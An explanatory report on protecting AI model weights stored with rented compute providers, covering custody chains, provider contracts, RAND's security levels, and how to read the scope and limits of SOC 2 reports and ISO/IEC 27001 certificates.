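# Security contracts, audit rights and compliance attestations for rented AI compute

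## What is being protected and who holds it

Many companies that develop large AI models train and run them on rented computers. A compute provider, such as the American company CoreWeave, buys accelerators (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic), installs them in data centers and rents them out, often for years and for billions of dollars. The developer's most valuable file sits on the provider's machines, in a building the developer may never have inspected. The developer relies partly on auditors' reports, certificates, government approvals and the terms of the rental contract for assurance that the file is safe.

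### Model weights

The file holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that represent what the model knows, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. To answer a question, the computer turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, to produce an output. The program that organises these multiplications is short by comparison. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes the weights as the end product of a developer's entire investment. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (report number RRA2849-1), RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,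 2026) put training costs for leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

A single copy of a model's weights lets a thief avoid nearly all the expense of developing the model. Building an equal model from scratch takes computing power, training data and the improvements in method that the developer worked out. According to RAND, running a stolen model takes its architecture (the layout into which the weights fit) and enough computing power to generate output. In 2024, RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief who has the weights might be able to infer the architecture from them.

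Holding the file also frees the thief from the developer's supervision. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that anyone who has a model's weights can bypass its safeguards. The developer also has no way to recall a copy. Bengio and colleagues make that point about weights published deliberately, but it applies equally to stolen weights that the thief has passed on. Because the original stays in place, the developer may never learn of the theft unless somebody notices the data leaving.

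Some properties of model weights help the defender. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up report, contrasts weights with research know-how, which can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. Weights are a single digital object, terabytes in size for the largest models, and most people who use a model never need to read the whole file. A developer can therefore keep it on few machines, behind narrow interfaces, and watch for large transfers.

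Encryption also helps protect the weights while they are in storage or moving across a network, but not while they are in use. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist but are far too slow for models of this size, so accelerators have to work with the decrypted numbers. On an ordinary system, the server fetches the encrypted file, obtains the key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the accelerators' memory, where they stay readable for as long as the model runs. For a popular model, that means around the clock on many machines. Even *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending against the most capable states, assumes that data is unencrypted in accelerator memory during computation and calls for tamper protection around it. Confidential computing, a hardware feature that shields memory from the machine's own administrator,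 can reduce the exposure, but ordinary systems don't use it.

Custody matters because whoever controls a server's firmware, or can attach equipment to it, starts much closer to the model weights than an outside hacker does.

### The chain of custody

The developer contracts directly with the compute provider. For example, the chief executives of CoreWeave and OpenAI signed a *Master Services Agreement* in May 2025, which CoreWeave has published in redacted form through the American securities regulator. It covers "bare metal" service, meaning that OpenAI rents whole machines and manages the software environment on them, while CoreWeave supplies all the equipment and personnel. Weights that OpenAI stores there would fall under what the agreement calls Processed Customer Data, a category broad enough to include any file in the customer's environment. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*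 with Meta has a similar structure, with Meta Platforms and its affiliates as the customer and the security standards in an exhibit.

Providers often rent space from a colocation landlord, which owns the building and controls its power, doors and guards. The provider signs the lease, and the developer normally has no contract with the landlord. A provider can also own part of its building, which gives it more say over physical access than a tenant has. In its quarterly filing for early 2026, CoreWeave (2026) listed among its uncertainties the cost of a joint venture to acquire and develop a data center campus in New Jersey.

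Some people also have physical access to the equipment. Under the OpenAI agreement, CoreWeave is responsible for "smarthands" support, meaning on-site technicians who swap failed parts and re-plug cables. A provider may employ these technicians or hire a contractor. The landlord also has contractors for cooling, power and fire systems, who work metres from the machines. Finally, hardware suppliers make the accelerators, servers and network switches, write much of the firmware and sometimes take back broken parts. Storage drives sent back to the factory keep their contents without power, unlike accelerator memory.

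The developer ordinarily has no contract with any of these parties for the cluster in question. By contrast, OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) requires suppliers of professional services that OpenAI hires itself to protect every system, person and process that handles its confidential data. A chiller technician hired by a landlord owes OpenAI nothing under that document. Any such duty reaches him only if every contract in the chain linking him to OpenAI includes it.

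OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave deals with part of this problem. CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written approval before it hands any "Core Aspect of the Services" to a subcontractor outside its own corporate group, and it is responsible for its subcontractors' acts as if they were its own. The list of subcontractors that OpenAI has already approved is redacted. The parties clearly expected some of OpenAI's confidential information to be held in other companies' buildings, because their definition of a security incident includes unauthorized access to a subcontractor's facilities. The public text doesn't specify whether a landlord counts as a subcontractor. A lease is not obviously a subcontract, and a cleaning firm hired by the landlord is even further removed from CoreWeave. The agreement also uses a wider term, "Representatives", which includes suppliers and consultants, and CoreWeave promises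 to cover third parties' claims that arise from its representatives' negligence. But when weights are stolen, the main victim is the developer, and that promise doesn't cover the developer's own losses.

### An invented deal

Published contracts omit most figures, so the arithmetic in this report uses an invented example. Suppose a developer rents a dedicated cluster from a compute provider for $600 million a year for five years. The provider leases the data hall from a landlord. The cluster holds a 1-terabyte weights file that cost the developer $1 billion to produce.

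The total price is $3 billion, or $50 million a month. This is modest by current standards. CoreWeave (2025) announced that its contracts with OpenAI were worth up to about $22.4 billion in total, more than seven times as much. Producing the weights costs as much as renting the cluster for 20 months.

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying one over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes. Over a connection a hundred times slower, it takes about 22 hours, which gives anyone monitoring the connection a fair chance of noticing. A technician with a portable drive can make the copy without an outside connection.

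The weights cost $1 billion to produce, but the damage from a theft could be smaller, since a model loses commercial value when a better one replaces it. It could also be far larger if a competitor or a foreign state gains years of progress, or if someone uses the model to do serious harm. The invented deal will use production cost as the measure of loss because an accountant can document it.

### Four kinds of assurance

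Before the developer in the hypothetical deal copies its weights onto the cluster, it can obtain four main kinds of assurance. Buyers often conflate them, but they differ in who pays, who may rely on them and what happens if they turn out to be wrong.

An accountant's opinion usually comes in a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm assesses the provider's description of its own controls. The provider chooses and pays the firm. The report is intended only for the provider, its customers and a few other informed readers, and customers commonly accept confidentiality terms before they see it. If the opinion is wrong, the accountant may face professional discipline, but the developer is in a weak position to sue because it never hired the accountant. Courts in New York, for instance, generally allow an outsider to sue an accountant for negligence only where their relationship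 came close to a contract.

The provider also pays for a certificate, typically one under the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. It hires a certification body, whose auditors check whether the provider's system for managing information security meets the standard. Anyone may read the certificate and use it to screen suppliers, but reading it gives nobody a claim to compensation. If a certificate proves undeserved, the usual remedy is for the certification body to suspend or withdraw it. An accreditation body supervises the certification body and can act against it.

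A government authorization shows whether a government is willing to use the service. Under FedRAMP, the American programme for cloud services that federal agencies use, the provider generally pays for its own preparation and an independent assessment, and a government official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can reuse the work. A private developer can treat the decision as evidence, but the official accepted the risk on the government's behalf and for the government's data. If the decision rested on false information, the government can withdraw the authorization and pursue the provider, but the developer has no part in either action.

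The contractual promise is the only one of the four that the provider makes directly to the developer. The developer pays for it as part of the price, can enforce it in court and may recover damages for a breach, up to any agreed limit. In the OpenAI agreement, CoreWeave warrants that it and its subcontractors will comply with a set of security standards. These include an exhibit of specific duties and must be at least as rigorous as industry standards from recognised bodies, such as SOC 2 and ISO. Outside its express promises, CoreWeave disclaims any warranty that customer data "will be secure", and OpenAI alone is responsible for securing its environment and data unless a breach of the standards by CoreWeave or a subcontractor caused the incident. So if a thief gets in despite full compliance, OpenAI bears most or all of the loss, and it would have to establish a breach before it could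 shift any of it.

For the developer in the invented deal, the promise is more useful than the other three combined for settling who pays. It may be less useful for judging whether the weights are safe, because a provider can sign a clause without changing anything in the data hall, while an auditor has at least looked at something.

### How strong an attacker

None of these assurances specifies the attacker it would withstand. RAND proposed a scale for this purpose, from SL1 to SL5, which defines each level by the kind of operation a system should be able to stop.

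| Level | Operations the system should stop | Attackers RAND has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups when the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
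| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount such operations more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations to which the strongest states give priority |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the attackers that level is meant to stop. For SL5 it asks only that this claim be plausible, and in 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach. Each level has a list of measures that builds on the lists for the levels below. RAND wrote the lists after interviewing about 30 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

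For someone who rents computers, the step from SL2 to SL3 matters most. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, although it counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. In a rented data hall, the people with inside access include the provider's technicians and the landlord's guards, so a tenant who aims for SL2 is in effect assuming that everyone in the chain of custody is honest. At SL3, RAND wants the whole supply chain secured, including the air conditioners. RAND says the levels are meant to inform security teams and are not a compliance regime, so a provider that advertises "SL3" is reporting its own assessment of its security.

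### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found security uneven across the industry. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds roughly to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. The research they reviewed indicates that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Some improvements could come fairly quickly, but securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. They add that there was no confirmed and publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025.

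National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time was permanently leaked. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks appear to have started with someone to whom the developer had given access.

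A later case comes closer to theft. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the one Fireworks discovered on October 6, a criminal group took billing information and access credentials. *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, adds that the attackers in some cases reached datasets and "partially created" AI models. If this second-hand account is accurate, the attackers may have taken unfinished weights, but it falls well short of a confirmed theft of a leading developer's finished model.

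In the other breach, on October 23, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later, according to Greig, they reached the machines through that provider, ran their own workload on them, and took datasets and other AI-related data. The software company Notion then had to tell some of its own customers that the Fireworks breaches had affected them.

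## Reading a SOC 2 report

The controls in a SOC 2 report are a company's safeguards and routines, from badge readers to reviews of who holds an administrator's password. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the rules for the report. The accountant who examines the controls writes the opinion and the test results, and the company writes nearly everything else.

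Most of these reports are confidential, but a few are publicly available online in full. Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report for Data Center Services*, posted by the internet body ICANN, covers 18 buildings that the colocation landlord ran in Düsseldorf and Frankfurt in 2023. Another is METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, largely on rented Amazon servers. Neither organization is a compute provider, but Digital Realty resembles the landlord in the invented deal, and METR is in roughly the developer's position because it keeps other companies' secrets about unreleased models on machines it doesn't own.

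### The criteria

The accountant measures the controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria, which fall into five categories. Security concerns unauthorized access, Availability concerns whether the service stays up, and Processing Integrity concerns whether the system handles data completely and accurately. Confidentiality covers information the company has agreed to keep secret, and Privacy covers personal information. Fitzgerald (2026) counts 61 criteria in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, a guide from the compliance-software company Secureframe. Security accounts for 33 of the criteria and is the only category that every report must include.

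The company being examined chooses which categories to include besides Security. METR chose Security alone, and Digital Realty chose Security and Availability. Someone storing model weights should ask for Confidentiality as well, although it adds only two criteria.

The current criteria date from 2017. *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) points out that in 2022 the AICPA revised the "points of focus", prompts an auditor may consider under each criterion, but did not change the criteria. The AICPA also published a new guide for auditors in October 2022, which Moss Adams' *Unpacking the AICPA's Updated SOC 2 Guide* (2022) calls valuable but not authoritative.

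According to Fitzgerald, the AICPA proposed a larger change in October 2026 that would cut the criteria to 50, and it is taking comments until January 15, 2027. The draft would add points of focus on how a company assesses its subcontractors and the hardware, software and AI models it gets from others. If the AICPA adopts it, the new criteria will apply to engagements that begin on or after December 31, 2027, so buyers will still be reading reports under the 2017 criteria for some time.

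### The auditor's opinion

The accountant's opinion comes first in the document, and a reader should start by checking whether the report is Type I or Type II. In a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly six months to a year. METR's is a Type I report as of August 1, 2025. The accountant concluded that the controls would meet METR's commitments if they operated effectively, but did not test whether they did. Digital Realty's is a Type II report that covers all of 2023. A new data hall has no operating history to test, so a Type I report may be all that its owner can offer.

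The auditor's conclusion takes one of four forms. In a clean, or "unqualified", opinion, the auditor concludes that the company met the criteria "in all material respects". An auditor can find several failures, list them further back in the report, and still give a clean opinion after judging that the company met the criteria anyway. In a qualified opinion, the auditor writes "except for" and describes what fell short. An adverse opinion means that the problems were too widespread for an exception to cover. An auditor who couldn't get enough evidence disclaims an opinion.

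A qualified opinion should not automatically rule out a provider. An auditor might qualify an opinion because managers missed annual staff appraisals, which is far less of a concern for the security of the model weights than a clean opinion on a system that excludes the data hall.

The opinion also lists who may use the report. Digital Realty's auditor, Schellman, included the landlord's business partners and prospective customers, and a notice at the front says that nobody else may rely on the report. In the invented deal, the landlord's customer is the compute provider, and the developer is the provider's customer, so such a list probably doesn't cover the developer. The developer should ask the landlord to confirm in writing that it does. The AICPA also has a general-use version, the SOC 3 report, which anyone may read, but it leaves out the detailed tests and so can't replace a SOC 2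 report for this purpose.

### Management's assertion

In the next section, the company's managers state that their description is fair and their controls are adequate. This section is about a page long, and readers tend to skip it.

Digital Realty's managers confirm these points "to the best of our knowledge and belief", which they define as the actual current knowledge of one person, the senior vice president of global operations. If a site manager in Frankfurt had known about a broken door and not reported it, the assertion would still have been true as worded.

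Readers can also check the assertion to see which company is making it. Schellman addressed its opinion to Digital Realty "together with" its subsidiaries, yet the description excludes services that subsidiaries and joint ventures provide, unless the report states otherwise. A tenant whose lease is with a local subsidiary would want Digital Realty to explain this discrepancy in writing.

### The system description

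The auditor examined only what the description covers. Under the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), that can be an entire company or a single division. The AICPA's *2018 SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2025) provides separate benchmarks for the description, but the company still decides what to include.

Digital Realty submitted five services for examination: space, physical security, cooling, fire protection and power. It excluded everything else it sells, including cross-connects, the cables that link one tenant's equipment to another's or to a network carrier. It apparently also excluded "remote hands" work, in which the landlord's staff handle a tenant's equipment on request. The description mentions the team that does this work, but the work isn't among the five services. Remote hands is one of the more relevant services for anyone worried about a technician with a portable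 drive.

Digital Realty also marked two Security criteria as not applicable. One deals with threats from outside the system's boundaries. The other, CC6.7, asks a company to restrict the "transmission, movement, and removal of information", which is about as close as SOC 2 comes to a rule against stealing model weights. Digital Realty explained that the systems examined don't send data outside their own boundary and that it doesn't manage tenants' logins. This is reasonable for a landlord, but a compute provider that gave the same answer would need to justify it.

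Within the boundary, the company designs its own controls and the auditor judges whether they meet the AICPA's criteria, as Fitzgerald explains. The criteria set goals but leave the means open. CC6.4, for instance, calls for restricting physical access to authorized personnel, but doesn't specify a type of lock or how often to check the list of badge holders. Controls differ even between the two public reports, with Digital Realty reviewing its user accounts once a year and METR every quarter.

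Two compute providers can both get clean SOC 2 reports even if their controls differ greatly in strength. Suppose one hypothetical provider's control is "A manager approves each request for access to the data hall," and another's is "Two people from different employers must be present whenever anyone opens a rack, and a third person reviews the video within a day." If staff at both companies do what their control describes, an auditor could give both a clean report. Yet at the first provider, a technician with an approved request could spend ten minutes alone at a rack without breaking any rule.

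This also affects how much a contract gains by citing SOC 2. CoreWeave promised OpenAI that it would follow standards at least as rigorous as industry ones such as SOC 2, but how strict that minimum is depends largely on the controls a company chooses to write for itself. Most of OpenAI's protection therefore has to come from the contract's exhibit of specific duties.

### The landlord and the customer

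Few providers control everything their service depends on. If an outside company's controls are necessary to the result, the AICPA calls that company a "subservice organization". A landlord that provides physical security will often be one. The provider can treat a subservice organization in two ways.

Providers usually handle a landlord's controls with a carve-out. The provider names the landlord, lists the types of controls it assumes the landlord operates, and leaves them out of the examination. METR does this with Amazon Web Services (AWS). It assumes that AWS guards the data centers and destroys old hardware, and METR's auditor states that it did not evaluate those controls. The auditor's opinion is therefore that METR's controls are adequate if AWS applies the ones METR assumed.

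A reader needs a second report to fill that gap. METR's managers review AWS's own SOC 2 report every year. In the invented deal, the developer would need to get the landlord's report and check that it lists the right building, covers the same months, and includes a test of each control the provider assumed the landlord had. If the landlord's report carves out its guard company, the developer would need a third document.

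Under the inclusive method, the provider's description includes the landlord's relevant controls, the provider's auditor tests them, and the landlord's managers sign their own assertion. The developer gets one document covering one period, with no gap to close, though the method doesn't make the landlord's physical security any stronger. The landlord has to cooperate, and one with many tenants would rather give them all the same report than admit each tenant's auditor. A developer paying $50 million a month might be able to insist on the inclusive method.

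If a provider rents its data halls but its report doesn't mention a landlord, the provider may have treated the landlord as an ordinary supplier with no role in security. The developer should then ask who decides which people can enter the halls.

Reports also list "complementary user entity controls", which are controls the provider assumes the customer operates. For bare-metal service, these might include managing operating system logins, encrypting storage and telling the provider when an employee leaves. If the developer neglects them, its weights can leak even when all the provider's own controls work as described.

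Tenants may still have such duties when a report lists no customer controls. Digital Realty states that it needs no customer controls to meet its commitments, but in the same description, each tenant keeps the list of people who can approve badges for its staff, and Digital Realty advises tenants to review access rights periodically. If a tenant leaves a dismissed employee on that list, that person may still be able to approve badges, and Digital Realty's auditor would have no reason to notice.

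### The tests and their exceptions

The longest part of a Type II report is a table with the company's controls on the left, the auditor's tests in the middle and the results on the right. The verbs in the middle column show how thoroughly the auditor checked each control. "Inquired" means the auditor asked about the control, "observed" means the auditor watched it in operation, and "inspected" means the auditor examined a record or a setting.

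Schellman observed the physical access controls at each of the 18 buildings, looking for two-factor entry, badges, visitor logs and escorts "as needed". For the yearly review of user accounts, it inspected records from only a sample of buildings. The report doesn't give the sample size, but if it were five, for example, any particular building would have had a 28% chance of being included. For the disposal of storage media, which matters a great deal to anyone whose model weights have been on a drive, Schellman inspected the policy and one example ticket.

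The table's length can mislead because the same control can appear more than once. Digital Realty's monthly management meeting on security and availability appears under seven criteria, and its intrusion detection system appears five times. The evidence that the meeting took place is a calendar invitation and the minutes for a sample of months.

Any result other than "No exceptions noted" deserves attention, but it doesn't always mean the control failed. The company may have changed the control partway through the period, or may never have needed to use it. For example, an auditor can't test the response to a break-in if none occurred that year. Schellman notes in its summary of the AICPA's guide that auditors should explain how a control that did not operate during the period might affect their opinion.

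When a control failed, the reader needs to know how many items the auditor tested, how many failed, and where. Suppose that in the invented deal the provider's auditor sampled 25 departed employees and found that two had kept working badges for three weeks. If 300 people left during the year, that 8% failure rate gives a best estimate of 24 who could still get in after leaving. The provider will probably reply that it has fixed the two cases, so the developer should ask whether anyone checked the other 275. Management's responses may also fall outside the audit. In Digital Realty's report, for example, Schellman states that it did not examine them.

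### What a sample can find

Auditors seldom check every event and usually draw a sample instead. If a control fails in a share *f* of events and the auditor samples *n* events, the probability that all of them are sound is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The probability of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

Schellman writes that it used professional judgement to set its sample sizes, but it doesn't disclose them. Auditors often take about 25 items for a control that operates every day.

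| How often the control fails | Chance of a failure in 1 item | In 25 items | In 60 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 10% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 1 time in 100 | 1% | 22% | 45% |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.6% |

An auditor who tests 25 items will very probably catch a control that staff ignore a tenth of the time. Sampling is meant to catch this kind of sloppy routine, which is useful because such routines are common and thieves benefit from them. But a clean sample of 25 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the true failure rate were 11%, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no failures.

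One malicious entry among 10,000 is a different matter. The sample contains it one time in 400. Taking 60 items instead of 25 hardly helps. To have a 95% chance of including that one entry, the auditor would have to check 9,500 of the 10,000. (The formula treats each draw as independent, which is close enough for small samples but not for one this large.)

Even these figures overstate the audit's chance of catching a bad entry, because they assume that the auditor would recognise it. Schellman tested access requests by checking whether each person in the sample had an approved request. A bribed technician also has one, so he passes if he is sampled. If he got in without leaving a record, he isn't on the list the auditor samples from.

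Some controls are settings that a computer applies in the same way every time, so an auditor can learn nearly as much from one inspection as from a hundred. Cameras, alarms and guards are there to catch thieves, and the auditor checks that they exist and that somebody responds to them. Auditors aren't expected to detect a theft months later from badge records. A buyer can reasonably conclude that the alarms worked when tested, but not that no theft took place.

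### Applying the steps to the invented deal

Suppose the compute provider in the invented deal gives the developer a Type II report with a clean opinion. The report covers January to December and carves out the landlord. The developer plans to copy its weights onto the cluster on September 1 of the following year.

A customer should first check that the report's system description covers the service it is renting. Many providers sell both a managed cloud platform, on which customers share machines, and bare metal, which gives one customer a whole machine. If the description covers only the managed platform, the auditor may not have examined how the provider hands over bare-metal machines and wipes them afterwards.

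Then it should check that the report lists the building by name or address. Digital Realty recommends that its customers confirm with their account executive which sites serve them. In a fast-growing business, the building will often be missing from the report. If the hypothetical landlord opened the data hall in April, a report for the previous calendar year can't cover it.

The management network, which is easier to miss, is the separate network that the provider's staff use to switch servers on and off, update their firmware and open a console when the operating system has crashed. Whoever controls it can operate at a level below the developer's software, close to where the model weights are held in memory. A system description may cover the customer website and its passwords in detail without mentioning this network. The developer should ask whether the auditor included it and which numbered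 controls cover it.

Finally, the description should identify, by job title and employer, the people who can reach the hosts (the physical servers) through that network or in person. "Authorized personnel" is too vague, because the developer needs to know whether it includes the contractors who swap failed parts, the landlord's guards and the engineers on call in another country.

By September 1, the report is also eight months out of date. Providers commonly offer a bridge letter to cover such a gap. Google Cloud's *SOC 2* page describes these letters as statements by the provider's own management that summarise material changes or issues since the report ended. No auditor tests their contents. A bridge letter is reasonable for the few weeks an auditor takes to finish, and Schellman signed its opinion on Digital Realty 79 days after the period closed. It is a poor substitute for eight months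 of testing, and it can't extend the report to a hall that opened in April, because the report never covered that hall. The developer could instead require a Type I report on the new hall before it copies the weights, and a Type II report that includes the hall within a year.

### What real providers disclose

CoreWeave does well on the first of these checks. It says it has achieved "SOC 2 Type II certification" (a loose use of "certification") for Bare Metal and for its Kubernetes service, which manages customers' software across many machines. To check the building and the management network, a customer has to read the report. CoreWeave's *Trust Center* offers audit reports under a confidentiality agreement.

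CoreWeave states that it requires its colocation providers to adhere to the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 frameworks for as long as their contracts last. This is useful, but a colocation provider can follow a framework without an accountant ever examining the building in question, so the customer should also ask for the colocation provider's report. CoreWeave also states that only its "authorized" employees and personnel can touch its infrastructure. The customer should ask whether "personnel" includes contractors.

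Google Cloud issues separate Type II reports for a small group of products, including its Bare Metal Solution, and customers have to request them through sales or support. Someone who rents those machines and downloads the main Google Cloud report may be reading about a different service. IBM likewise publishes separate PwC reports on its Virtual Private Cloud and its Public Cloud Platform.

Cloudflare's *SOC 2* page lists the products its report covers, including Workers AI, which runs AI models for customers. According to the page, Cloudflare adds new features to the report on an annual audit cycle, so a feature can be on sale for some time before an auditor examines it.

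All this concerns what honest reports cover. Some reports are careless or even fabricated, which is a separate problem.

### What a clean report supports

A provider's report passes every check if it is a recent, clean Type II report that covers the right service, building, network and staff, and the landlord has a matching report. The developer could then reasonably believe that the provider approves access before granting it, promptly removes access for most people who leave, records changes to its systems, keeps its cameras running and has people who answer alarms. These practices stop a good deal of ordinary crime, and a provider without them shouldn't hold anyone's model weights.

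The report would still contain little about a capable thief. The auditor won't have tested whether someone could alter a server's firmware, read an accelerator's memory or send a terabyte out of the building without setting off an alarm, unless the provider has written controls covering those risks. The SOC 2 criteria have no equivalent of RAND's security levels. SL3 assumes that some staff who follow the procedures are untrustworthy, whereas a SOC 2 examination broadly assumes that they can be trusted.

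Accountants can fairly reply that they never designed the report to rate resistance to a particular attacker. In Digital Realty's report, the auditor, Schellman, offers "reasonable, but not absolute" assurance and warns that people can circumvent controls. It also notes that the description serves the common needs of many readers and may omit what matters to one of them. Schellman tested whether Digital Realty met its own commitments, and the relevant one is to maintain "commercially reasonable industry standards" for physical security. Few people would take that to mean the data center can hold off an intelligence agency, and a buyer who treats the opinion as a promise that it can is misreading it.

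A large customer can get a more demanding examination by negotiating stricter commitments from the provider, because the auditor judges controls against those commitments. A general report won't include them, because it describes commitments common to most customers. But a developer renting a dedicated cluster for $600 million a year could ask for a separate report on that cluster, covering, for example, a commitment that nobody works alone on a machine that has held the model weights. The auditor could test whether two people were present each time, but not whether both were honest. The fee for the report would almost certainly be small compared with the rent.

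## Checking the scope of an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

Providers often send an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate along with a SOC 2 report. The certificate lists an organization, a scope, one or more addresses and an expiry date, but no tests or exceptions. To learn which controls it covers, the developer has to request a separate document, the Statement of Applicability.

### What the certifier certifies

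An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers an information security management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to find risks to its information and decide what to do about them. The certifier doesn't rate how hard the organization would be to breach. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2024) for the American data center company Sabey warns readers not to infer that A-LIGN has certified any of Sabey's products, processes or services.

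ISO/IEC 27001 leaves much to the organization's own judgement. ISO/IEC 27006-1, which sets rules for certifiers, lists several ways to treat a risk, including making the event less likely, sharing the risk through contracts or insurance, and choosing to retain it (ISO, 2024). A provider could therefore identify the risk that a bribed technician steals a customer's weights, choose to retain it, and still conform to ISO/IEC 27001 if it followed its own criteria and the responsible manager approved.

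The provider also tends to measure the risk to itself. Suppose that in the invented deal both sides put the chance of such a theft at 1% a year, and that extra guards costing $3 million a year would halve it. The developer would lose $1 billion in a theft, so the guards would save it $5 million a year on average. If the contract limits the provider's liability to $100 million, the guards would save the provider only $500,000 a year, and it could reasonably decline to hire them. This ignores the damage to the provider's reputation, which might be considerable. The standard requires an organization to take its customers' requirements into account, so the developer can change this calculation by making the guards a requirement of the contract.

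### From risk assessment to certificate

An organization starts by setting the scope of its management system, which can cover the whole company or one department. Within that scope, it identifies risks, gives each an owner, estimates their likelihood and consequences, and ranks them. It then writes a treatment plan and chooses controls.

Next the organization compares those controls with the reference list in Annex A of the standard, to check that it hasn't missed any it needs. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls: 37 organizational, 8 concerning people, 14 physical and 34 technological. Like the SOC 2 criteria, they are brief and leave the organization to decide how to implement them.

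The Statement of Applicability lists the controls the organization considers necessary, why it needs them, and whether it has implemented them. It also explains why the organization excluded any reference controls. A company that writes no software can sensibly exclude secure coding. A provider has a weaker justification for excluding physical entry controls because its landlord operates them, since the risk remains. The provider should mark those controls as applicable and explain how it supervises the landlord.

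The certifier then audits in two stages. In stage 1, auditors read the organization's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, inspect records and look at controls in operation. The organization must correct any major failure to meet the standard before it gets the certificate, but the certifier will usually accept a plan for correcting a minor one. A buyer can ask to see both the major and minor findings.

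The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a renewal audit at the end, as Salesforce's *ISO 27001* page describes. For example, Certi-Trust (2025) certified the Luxembourg arm of the colocation company Portus from October 31, 2025 to October 30, 2028, against a Statement of Applicability dated five weeks before the certificate took effect.

### Scope on real certificates

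Large cloud companies tend to define scope by product. Bureau Veritas' *Certificate* for IBM lists individual cloud services, including load balancers, several kinds of storage and the hardware modules that protect encryption keys, and gives additional sites on later pages. Google Cloud publishes a table of the services its certificates and audit reports cover. A customer of either company should check that the exact product it is ordering is listed.

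Specialised AI clouds often publish less. *Security you can trust* (Shayestehmehr, 2026) announced that the AI cloud company Crusoe had earned an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The announcement claims validation across Crusoe's "entire infrastructure stack", but the scope it describes covers only the cloud platform and a service that runs models for customers, and it names no data centers. Crusoe posts its public certificates in its online trust center and supplies the Statement of Applicability under a confidentiality agreement. Nebius, another AI cloud company, says on its *ISO/IEC 27001* page that an external auditor certified it, but does not name the auditor, the services or the sites.

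CoreWeave lists ISO/IEC 27001 among its standards and certifications and refers customers to a separate list of certification status by product. It writes in its technical documentation that it "aligns" its security programs with the standard. A company can align its programs with a standard without being certified, so a customer should ask for the certificate that covers Bare Metal.

Colocation companies define scope mainly by building. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* for Equinix is 29 pages long and consists almost entirely of addresses. It covers cross-connects, which the scope of Digital Realty's SOC 2 report does not, and "Smart Hands" work by Equinix's technicians. Schellman qualifies the services at each data center with "where applicable", so a tenant has to confirm that Smart Hands is in scope at its site.

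A street address may not be precise enough to identify what a certificate covers. At 350 East Cermak Road in Chicago, Schellman lists the fifth, sixth and eighth floors as three separate data centers, so a tenant on another floor couldn't rely on any of those entries.

The certified company can be a different member of the corporate group from the one that signs the tenant's contract. DNV's *Management System Certificate* for the colocation provider Green Mountain covers its Norwegian company and the sites listed in an appendix. NQA certified the group's British company separately, for the design, construction, site security and maintenance of one data center in Romford. Neither certificate would help a tenant whose contract was with a third Green Mountain company. TÜV SÜD's *Certificate* (2025) for the German cloud service STACKIT lists the certified organization as Schwarz Digits KG, "represented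 by" STACKIT GmbH & Co. KG. A customer that contracts with STACKIT GmbH & Co. KG should ask the certifier whether the certificate covers that company too.

A cloud company can include rented halls in the scope of its own certificate. The public directory of the British certifier BSI lists 12 sites under a certificate that appears to belong to the French cloud company Scaleway. Six of them are colocation halls in the Netherlands and Poland, in buildings run by Equinix, Iron Mountain and others. Their inclusion means that Scaleway's management system covers its work in those halls, but not that BSI examined the landlords' own guards. A separate certificate for hosting French health data leaves out all six halls, so a buyer can't assume that one site list applies to every certificate a company holds.

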